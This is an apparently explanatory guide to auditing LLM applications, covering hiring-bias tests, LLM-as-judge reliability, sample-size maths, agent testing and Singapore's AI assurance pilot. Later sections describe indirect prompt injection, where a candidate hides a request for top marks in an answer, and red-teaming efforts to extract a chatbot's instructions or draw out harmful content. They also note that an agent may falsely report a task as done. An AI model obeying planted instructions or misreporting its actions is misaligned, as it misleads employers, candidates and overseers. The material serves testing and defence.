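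Holding the answers fixed also makes the test a bad substitute for the impact ratio in Local Law 144. Disparate impact often arises because the groups differ in some way that the tool penalises. Suppose the interview scorer rewards confident self-promotion, and women applying to one employer promote themselves less. The tool could give "Daniel" and "Danielle" identical scores for identical answers and still reject women at a higher rate than men, because their real answers differ. The test checks whether the tool treats like candidates alike, but measuring outcomes for each group requires data from real applicants.

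Synthetic tests also depend on the model recognising each candidate's group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnicity of candidates from a sample of their résumés. The models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates almost every time, but Native American candidates only 48% of the time and white candidates only 8%, mostly because they answered that the ethnicity could not be determined. Those résumés listed affiliations as well as names. Eightfold's test relied on names alone, and it is hard to think of a name that indicates "two or more races". Similar scores for two groups may mean only that the model did not recognise which group each candidate belonged to.

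When a language model plays the candidate, changing the name may also change its answers. A difference in scores could then come from the simulated candidate or from the tool, and the two effects could even cancel out. MIND's fixed answers avoid this problem. A name also cannot reproduce an accent, which matters for a product that transcribes speech before scoring it. For a tool like AI Interviewer, the auditor would learn more by recording real people with a range of accents reading the same answers.

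### Does the result hold in realistic conditions?

Many developers instruct the model to ignore race and gender, which works well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested Black or white, male or female candidates, and asked whether to interview each one. With any of the four instructions and little other context, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was close to zero.

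The researchers then made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gaps reappeared, even though the instructions against bias stayed in place. The open model Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

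The models also reacted to proxies. On résumés without names, they favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college. A college may suggest prestige or region as well as race, so this alone would not prove that the models were responding to race.

The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found that none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender. An auditor may find stereotypes by reading explanations, but finding none is not evidence that the decision was fair.

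Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy. They located the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to race and gender, then shifted each activation to a neutral midpoint along those directions as the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in the four open models they treated. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the software company that makes the interview scorer could not use it on a model that another company hosts.

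Telling a model to behave like a fair-minded expert is no more dependable. Keita and colleagues asked their five models to estimate a salary for each candidate while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The expert role made the gap smaller in some models and larger in others.

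The male and female résumés in that study differed in both name and wording, so a further experiment on 300 résumés tested the two separately. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three of four models in the recruiter role, but for only one of four in the expert role. Stereotypically male wording raised it in every case. A perturbation test that changed all of these at once would have detected the gap but exaggerated the effect of the name.

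One of these studies points to an advantage for women in interview decisions, and the other to an advantage for men in salary estimates. They do not contradict each other, because they used different models, prompts and résumés. Together they show why an auditor cannot settle whether a model is "biased against women" in general and should instead test the decision that the application makes.

The models in both studies are now old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about a current product. Both studies also concern hiring, so a lender would need its own tests. The need for auditors to test the employer's full prompt should outlast these results, because a paragraph about company culture can undo a fairness instruction that worked without it. This limits the Eightfold audit, which covered default questions and scoring criteria that customers can change.

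### Why one audit cannot detect rejection everywhere

Even a perfect audit of one employer's tool would miss a harm that arises when many employers use the same model. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar systems "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If they decide independently, an applicant's chance of rejection by all 20 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If they all use the same model with the same instructions and job description, they may all reject the same 75%. In both cases, every employer selects 25% of applicants and every impact ratio could be 1.00, so an auditor who sees only one employer's records cannot tell which case applies.

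Choosing different models has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market of 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

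The best evidence from real hiring comes from an older kind of tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended 4% for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure the applicants' quality, and pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so language models may not produce the same pattern.

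The pymetrics records also show that pooled data can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all applications, the impact ratio for Black applicants was about 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio was below 0.80 and statistically significant in 10.6% of the positions with enough data.

There is a serious case against giving correlated errors much weight. If 80% of a test's questions are easy and 20% are very hard, two models that get every easy question right and every hard one wrong will succeed and fail together every time. Two independent models, each with an 80% chance of getting any question right, would do so only 68% of the time. The extra agreement comes from the questions and requires no connection between the models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed benchmark data allowing for question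 difficulty, and much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared or even reversed. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study.

But this correction can be too large. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared as they added more varied models.

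In hiring, the equivalent of a hard question is an applicant poorly suited to the job. If twenty employers all reject that applicant, they may all be right. Shared models could also benefit some applicants. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the offers went to fewer people, who could then choose among them. A high rate of applicants being rejected by every employer is therefore not enough to show that models are excluding people unfairly.

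A comparison of otherwise identical applicants largely avoids this objection. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models pairs of synthetic candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They made eight versions of one candidate in each pair, changing only the name and graduation date to indicate race, sex and age, and ran each version 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% after the further training that makes them usable assistants. Most of the added agreement between models seems to concern qualifications, since the trained models' choices also depended more on how well candidates matched the job.

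The older and younger versions had the same qualifications, so qualifications cannot explain the difference by age. The trained models excluded 20.1% of the candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. The profiles were short and synthetic and the models were fairly small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real hiring. Employers could still miss this kind of shared bias even if all of them complied with Local Law 144, which does not require a comparison by age.

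## How is accuracy measured when there is no single right answer?

The lender's auditor could compare each decision with what the borrower later did. An auditor can't check free text this way, because two good reasons for the same interview score may share almost no words. Summaries, emails and chatbot answers present the same problem. An auditor can still measure the accuracy of such text, but must first decide what counts as accurate and who or what will judge it.

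### Four choices behind a test

A test of free text depends on four choices: the property to test, the test cases, the measure and the grader. AI Verify Foundation lists much the same four in its report on the Singapore pilot. Suppose the employer wants to know whether recruiters can trust the interview scorer's reasons. The auditor might test whether every statement about a candidate is supported by what the candidate said. The test cases could be 300 past answers with the scorer's reasons, the measure could be the share of reasons with at least one unsupported statement, and the grader could be an experienced recruiter.

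Each choice can change the result. Suppose every reason contains four statements, and 5% of all statements lack support. An auditor who counts statements will report a 5% failure rate, but one who counts reasons could report as much as 20%, because a single unsupported statement makes the whole reason fail. If the errors are distributed at random, the figure is about 18.5%.

Of the 17 organisations in the pilot, 13 had trouble finding suitable test cases. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, including common questions and those where a mistake would do the most harm. The set also needs questions that the application should decline to answer. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, creates these by removing a piece of information from the knowledge base and then asking about it. If the application answers anyway,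 it is relying on something other than its documents.

Public benchmarks rarely match an employer's own documents and questions. A benchmark's answers may also have been in the model's training data, and an auditor cannot check this when another company holds that data. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by testing models on newspaper articles published after their training data ended. An employer can similarly test a model on recent interviews.

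### "Supported" and "not contradicted"

Suppose a candidate says, "I ran a team of six at a call centre. Two of them had stopped speaking, so I met each one separately and changed the rota." The interview scorer gives this answer a 4, with the explanation that the candidate managed a team of six, met the colleagues separately, resolved the conflict and has several years of management experience.

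| Statement in the reason | Supported by the answer? | Not contradicted by the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed a team of six | Yes | Yes |
| Met the colleagues separately | Yes | Yes |
| Resolved the conflict | No | Yes |
| Has several years of management experience | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **50%** | **100%** |

The candidate never said that the conflict ended or how long the job lasted. Testing tools often call their measure "faithfulness", but AI Verify Foundation warns that the word can refer to the measure in either column. The interview scorer needs the first, because invented experience could determine who gets a job. The second might be enough for a marketing draft that is free to add general knowledge.

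Neither score measures omissions, so IMDA recommends also measuring completeness, which is the number of accurate statements in the output divided by the number in an ideal output. If a recruiter's ideal reason would contain five points and the application gives two of them, completeness is 40%. IMDA suggests measuring conciseness too, because a summary that copies its source word for word would score perfectly on both support and completeness.

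Simple counts also give every statement equal weight. AI Verify Foundation notes that a wrong polyp count can make an entire summary of a colonoscopy report useless. An answer may also be faithful to its source and still be wrong, for example if the employer's scoring guide is out of date.

### Rules, experts and language models as graders

A rule-based check is a short program with fixed logic. It costs little to run, gives the same result every time and works well for dates, amounts and multiple-choice answers, but it works poorly for paraphrases. IMDA's example is "The cat sleeps on the sofa" and "A feline snoozes on the couch", which mean the same thing but share only two words. Treating sentences with different meanings as equivalent is a more dangerous mistake. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by one word, so a measure of word overlap would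 rate them as nearly identical.

Human experts can recognise both problems, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. An auditor should have at least two experts grade some of the same cases independently and should report how often they agree. If two recruiters disagree about a fifth of the reasons, a single accuracy figure means little until they agree on what they are looking for.

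An LLM judge receives the application's output, usually with the original question, the source and some written criteria, and returns a verdict. It can grade thousands of outputs in the time an expert needs for a few dozen. Human reviewers and LLM judges were the most common graders in the pilot. One was used in 14 of the 17 tests and the other in 13, but the report's table and text disagree on which. IMDA advises that LLM judges should supplement experts, not replace them, especially when the stakes are high.

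### How far can an auditor trust an LLM judge?

Part of any agreement between a judge and a human is luck. If two graders each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 85% observed agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.70. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the judge with the highest kappa agreed with human experts 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85% figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them.

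The same judges varied much more on JudgeBench, where the questions have objectively correct answers. The top two matched the answer key about 96% of the time, while several others matched it only about 65% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A judge's performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another, so the auditor has to test the judge on the application's own outputs.

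In medicine, how closely AI judges agree with human experts depends heavily on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies and found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but only 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The lower scores partly reflect disagreement among clinicians themselves. In one study, a panel of models agreed with clinicians at 0.47, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.43. The studies also often omitted checks on the judge, as 13 used no human experts and 36 did not test the judge for any bias.

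Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the time, although the winner was only about 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57% of the time. The judges may still have been right, because a longer summary may contain more of what matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests length and completeness separately by padding some answers and cutting others short. Several judges preferred padded answers and Claude slightly preferred the originals, but all of them usually recognised a more complete answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, so the preference seems to depend on the judge and its instructions.

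The order of the two summaries had a larger effect. When Zarei and colleagues swapped them, the judges changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They tended to favour the summary next to the article. The disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could answer "equal" and were made to reflect on each criterion first. An auditor can avoid the problem by grading each output separately, or can run every comparison in both orders.

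Language models can favour their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 real questions from clinicians and then ranked all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from answer quality, the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, and the effect remained when they ranked without written criteria.

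Evidence is mixed on whether models used as judges favor other models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) checked three families and found no such preference. Choosing a judge from a different family than the application's model is a sensible precaution, but an outside auditor can do this only if the developer discloses which model the application uses. Even then, the judge may miss the application's errors because both models learned from similar data.

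A judge model can also give different verdicts on identical material. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had one judge, with its temperature at zero, compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times. The mean rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%, and the verdicts on a fifth of the pairs were not unanimous, although the overall winner was the same in every run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one older judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

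Running the judge several times lets an auditor average out this kind of noise, but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found essay-scoring judges that were consistently wrong, each in its own direction. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position. A vendor who reports only that its judge is "95% consistent" has not shown that the judge is accurate.

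### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the auditor can correct the overall failure rate. This takes a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both the judge and human experts have graded. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The judge's observed failure rate combines real failures and false alarms:

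observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the interview scorer's reasons and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true failure rate is then 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. Among 1,000 reasons, the judge would flag about 32 of the 35 bad ones and about 48 of the 965 good ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

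Epidemiologists have long used this correction, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of the calibration set. The paper's formula estimates the share of correct outputs, so an auditor who counts failures has to swap the definitions of sensitivity and specificity.

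The interval is often wide. If the judge graded 1,000 reasons and the experts calibrated it on 100 bad reasons and 200 good ones, the method from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from zero to about 7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all the reasons are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimate a lot. With 2,000 good reasons in the calibration set and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 1% to 6%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then using the remaining expert time on whichever group would reduce the uncertainty most.

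The correction works poorly when the judge is weak. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses, and a small denominator magnifies every error in the calibration. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the corrected intervals were too wide to be much use, but some uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. Other methods gave narrower intervals that did contain it. One starts with the failure rate experts found in the calibration set, then adjusts it according to how the judge's results differ between that set and the full test.

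The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the calibration set and in the test. A judge that favours long answers will break this assumption if one set has longer answers than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The correction's denominator was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and sharing one calibration between models could make the worse model look better. The interview scorer's auditor needs to calibrate the judge on that scorer's own outputs, and recheck the calibration if the underlying model changes.

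### How many cases are enough?

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is approximately 3 ÷ n. The bound is about 1% for 300 cases and almost 6% for 50 cases, which is within IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic.

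Rare failures need far more cases. The Starter Kit and the pilot report both state that about 10,000 prompts will catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The figure comes from a guest article in the pilot report by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, a testing firm, and it is wrong. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 99.99% confidence, the number of prompts must be

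n = ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

Even 95% confidence takes about 30,000. Mohiuddin's practical conclusion, that brute-force testing for rare failures is unworkable, is stronger with the correct numbers.

Using an LLM judge makes the problem worse. A set of 92,000 outputs with a failure rate of 0.01% would contain about nine real failures. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would also flag about 4,600 good outputs, and a person would have to read every flagged output to find the nine. If the judge missed a tenth of real failures, the auditor would also need more than 100,000 prompts to reach the same confidence.

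These calculations require cases that are independent and representative of real use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions are not 300 independent cases. Repeating a question also adds less information than asking a new one. Suppose an auditor runs 100 questions ten times each, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 results provide about as much information as 182 independent cases (1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

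Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether the application is consistent. A 10% failure rate can come from an application that is erratic and fails on every question one time in ten. It can also come from one that always fails on the same tenth of the questions, which is a gap its developer can look for. IMDA recommends reporting the average, best and worst results across runs. An auditor on a tight budget can run the full set once and repeat only the borderline cases.

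### Testing the parts as well as the whole

An output test can show that the interview scorer gave a bad reason, but not why it did. A component test can often locate the fault. IMDA describes running one component by itself, or switching it off to see how the whole application's results change. To test the search that fetches the employer's scoring guide, the auditor can list the passages it should retrieve for each question, and a simple program can count how many the search finds.

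Combining the two kinds of test gives four possibilities:

| | Search found the right guide | Search found the wrong guide |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reason** | The application worked as intended | The model was lucky or relied on general knowledge |
| **Bad reason** | The model ignored or misread the guide | The search failed, and the model may have a fault too |

An auditor who checked only outputs would pass every case in the top row. The top-right case still has a hidden fault, because the system answered without the right guide, and the next question may depend on something only that guide contains.

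Component tests can also reduce the need for an LLM judge. In the pilot, the testers of a hospital's report summariser used ordinary programs to check the facts it extracted and the recommendation that followed from them. For rare failures, testing a control directly may be much more efficient than testing many outputs. If the interview scorer's output filter should reject any score outside 1 to 5, the auditor can feed it a 7 without waiting for the model to produce one.

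These tests require the application developer's cooperation. Testers of four pilot applications had trouble because they could not get detailed records of what happened inside the applications.

### Setting the pass mark first

Under IMDA's approach, developers identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, run the tests, then assess the results. Setting thresholds before testing prevents anyone from fitting them to the results, just as auditors in a traditional audit choose the fairness measure in advance. IMDA allows developers to raise or lower a threshold afterwards if they have evidence for the change and document it. For instance, a developer might accept more errors after adding a human check that catches them.

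Some thresholds are absolute. IMDA recommends zero test failures for the most serious harms, such as illegal content, but acknowledges that an application may still fail in cases outside the test. Other thresholds are comparative and require the application to do at least as well as the people who used to do the job, or as its own previous version. A high average score should not excuse a severe failure. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single piece of harmful specialist advice requires investigation regardless of the overall score.

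A threshold should also include a required level of certainty. Suppose the employer decided in advance to accept at most 5% bad reasons. The corrected estimate of 3.5% is below that limit, but its interval extends to about 7%, so the test has not shown that the interview scorer meets the standard. If the employer requires the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, the auditor can calculate beforehand how many cases and expert grades the test will need.

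When an application misses its threshold, the auditor should read the failed cases before concluding that the application performed badly. IMDA notes that a very low score sometimes results from errors by the LLM judge.

### Agents that take actions

An agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions, and its model chooses each one in turn. Suppose the software company extends the interview scorer into an agent that also checks recruiters' calendars, invites the best candidates and updates their records. The agent's actions now matter much more than how well its final message is written.

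The auditor should first check the end state. The agent may report that it has invited everyone when one invitation failed, so the auditor needs to look at the calendars, sent messages and recruitment records. Checking what should not have changed, such as other candidates' records, is just as important. The test is safest when run on a copy of the employer's systems that uses fictitious candidates and is restored to the same starting point before each run.

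An agent can reach the correct end state through bad steps. It might have opened confidential medical notes, or sent the invitations before a recruiter approved them. It is better to check its steps against rules than against a fixed script, which would be too strict because it may be equally acceptable to check the calendar before or after reading the scores. The rules cover which steps must happen, which must never happen and which must happen in a certain order. Ordinary programs can check most of these rules from a log of the agent's tool calls.

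Singapore's guidance covers agents only briefly so far. IMDA leaves methods for testing them to future versions of the Starter Kit, and only 3 of the 17 pilot applications used a language model to direct an agent's work. But AI Verify Foundation concludes that checking intermediate steps, which is optional for simpler applications, is necessary for agents.

Long tasks also require each step to be much more reliable. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

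Real steps are seldom independent. One misread instruction can spoil every later step, while a capable agent may notice a mistake and fix it. If the agent in this example caught and repaired 80% of its failed steps, its effective success rate per step would rise to 99.8% and it would complete about 96% of tasks. Multiplying the per-step success rates without allowing for repairs would seriously underestimate the task success rate, so auditors have to measure it by running whole tasks.

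## Which other risks need testing, and how have live applications been tested?

An application can be accurate, treat every group alike and still do harm. The interview scorer might insult a candidate or reveal someone else's answers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, the final version of IMDA's Starter Kit covers five common risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and adversarial prompts (inputs written to make the application misbehave). A bias and accuracy audit leaves out leaks, adversarial prompts and most undesirable content. It also doesn't test whether the application breaks the rules of the deployer's industry or refuses legitimate requests, both of which deployers care about a great deal.

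### Risks outside a bias and accuracy audit

What counts as harmful content depends on the audience. AI Verify Foundation reports that Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities there. Synapxe, which runs a health chatbot, worried about replies on mental health and alcohol. A general list of slurs and threats would miss much of this content, so someone who knows the users has to write or check the test cases.

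An application can leak only information it can access, so an auditor should start by listing the documents, records and instructions that the model can receive, and who is entitled to see each of them. For the interview scorer, the list includes the employer's scoring guide and, once the scorer becomes an agent, every candidate's record. The auditor can then add an invented record with a distinctive detail to a test copy of the system and check whether that detail reaches anyone who should not see it. Removing the model's access to a record is much safer than telling the model to keep it secret.

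A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as a command. This risk is known as indirect prompt injection. For example, a candidate could hide a request for top marks in an interview answer. The auditor can check for this by adapting the perturbation test to score the same answers with and without a planted instruction. Any consistent difference means that the instruction affected the scores.

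Breaches of sector rules are harder to spot because the text may still be fluent and true. Standard Chartered, whose application drafts emails to wealthy clients, was concerned that drafts might not follow regulations and internal policies on investment advice. AI Verify Foundation (2025) gives the example of a road-safety chatbot whose answers contradict the official road rules. Testers have to turn each rule into test cases, and they usually need a compliance officer's help.

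Refusals are the usual side effect of fixing the other problems. Suppose a social worker applying for a job describes how she handled an assault. A strict input filter might block her answer as violent, leaving her with no score. The application would still pass a safety test because it produced no harmful text.

The rate of mistaken refusals depends heavily on whether an auditor divides by legitimate requests or by refusals. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 100 that it should decline, and refuses 30 of the legitimate ones and 90 of the others. It has refused 3% of legitimate requests, but 25% of its refusals (30 of 120) were mistakes. Changi Airport used the second measure, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. If the developer tightens the filter so that it blocks 99 of the 100 improper requests but also 150 legitimate ones, a report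 on safety alone would show an improvement. An auditor therefore has to report both the rate of legitimate requests refused and the rate of improper requests answered.

### Red teaming

Red teaming means probing a system interactively for failures that a fixed test set would miss. People or another language model can do it, and each attempt can build on what the last one revealed. It suits risks that involve an opponent, who is not limited to the questions in a test set. Internal applications may need it too, because an employee might try to extract confidential material. In Singapore's pilot, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose intellectual property and its own instructions.

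A red team looks for failures, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will meet one. The rule that n cases without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n on the failure rate doesn't apply either, because it assumes independent cases that represent real use. If a red team finds nothing, an auditor can conclude only that people with that much skill, time and access did not break the application. A report on red teaming therefore needs to give the hours spent, the team's access and the number of attempts.

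### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The largest published body of field experience with these tests comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. Its 33 participants, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, were 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that the foundation calls deployers, although five of the 17 had built their applications for business clients. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. Fifteen of the testing firms tested an application, and the other, Ragas, only gave advice.

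The ground rules required each application to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, audio or video), and to be live or intended for live use. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application. They had to test the application, not just the underlying model, and run technical tests instead of checking whether the organisation followed its procedures.

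According to AI Verify Foundation, 16 of the 17 applications were live in production, but its chart shows 9 in full production, 7 in beta or open to selected users, and 1 still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. A person checked the output in 12 cases. Because the organisations took part willingly and most of the tools were internal, these applications are probably not typical of the market.

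Each deployer named the risks it cared about most, and the testers covered as many as they had time for. Inaccuracy was the most common risk, at 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the application's use followed at 9 each, then reputational damage and unfair bias at 5 each. Security and data disclosure were at only 3 each, although 13 of the applications searched a collection of documents before answering.

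For test data, the foundation's summary describes datasets written for the specific application as the most common choice. The chart gives a slight lead to simulation, in which testers generate large numbers of realistic or unusual situations:

| Type of test data | Applications |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 |
| Data specific to the application | 9 |
| Red teaming | 7 |
| Public or standard benchmarks | 5 |

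The bar labelled "Classification or Recommendation" appears to be mislabelled and to show benchmarks, because it is the only bar left for the fourth method the text describes. Many tests combined several methods, so the numbers add up to more than 17.

The figures for graders conflict more openly:

| Grader | Total in the foundation's table | Figure in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 14 | 13 |
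| LLM judge | 13 | 14 |
| Rule-based logic | 9 | 10 |
| Measures of word overlap or similarity | 5 | Not given |
| Smaller model that is not a language model | 4 | 4 |

With the two columns in conflict, the claim that LLM judges were the single most popular grader is not safe to repeat.

Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, too few to rule out rare failures, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the tests took the two organisations a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Much of that time went into choosing what to test.

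Getting suitable test data was the most common obstacle, reported for 13 applications. Confidentiality and security restrictions held up five tests, and slow or limited connections to the application also held up five. Testers of four applications struggled to get enough time from the deployer's experts, and results were hard to repeat in three tests. Better testing software would help with slow connections, but it would not give experts such as doctors or compliance officers more time to label cases.

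### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when the patient should return. The application uses a fine-tuned version of Claude on a government platform called PAIR. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains that the hospital hoped to use the application at scale without a person checking every summary. The hospital already had an automatic quality score from a popular open-source tool, but was not sure that the score matched expert judgement.

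The consulting firm SoftServe divided the application's task into two steps: extracting eight facts from the reports, such as the number and size of polyps, and applying an American clinical guideline to those facts. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with those medical experts had recorded for about 100 anonymised past reports, and the application's recommendations with the experts'. It also wrote the guideline as a decision tree in ordinary code, to check whether the recommendations followed from the extracted facts. Finally, it checked for contradictions, such as a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) that nevertheless listed the size of the largest one.

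The most useful finding was that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation even when it had the facts wrong. Suppose a guideline calls for an early return visit if a patient has either one large polyp or several small ones. An application that miscounts the small polyps will still give the right advice to a patient who also has a large one, but the wrong advice to one who doesn't. SoftServe found that the decision tree's code also left out some unusual cases.

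Checking facts separately also shows how demanding the hospital's goal is. If the application extracted each of the eight facts correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 8% of summaries would contain at least one wrong fact (1 − 0.99⁸). SoftServe suggested attaching the source text to each fact so that a reviewer could check it quickly, and sending cases with low confidence scores to a person. Sending cases to a person this way depends on whether the scores reliably predict errors, which would need a separate test.

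The whole exercise took around 30 hours and had low computing costs, so it was one of the cheaper designs in the pilot. However, the hospital changed its prompt slightly to produce the facts in a format that code could read, so SoftServe did not test exactly the version that staff had been using. The participants also acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. The design works because the guideline is a set of explicit rules, and nobody could write a similar decision tree for judging whether an interview answer shows leadership.

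### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's AskMax answers the public's questions on topics such as check-in, transit and shops. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested the application for different problems. PRISM Eval tried to make it produce harmful content, and Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers.

PRISM Eval's software sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and misinformation, and refined them based on the replies. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The main result was the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply. No industry standard defines how many steps are enough, so the airport had to judge the number against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared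 AskMax with plain language models, but the comparison is weak because AskMax adds filters and a document search. The firm had designed its tool mainly for testing models, and the participants concluded that it needed more techniques suited to complete applications.

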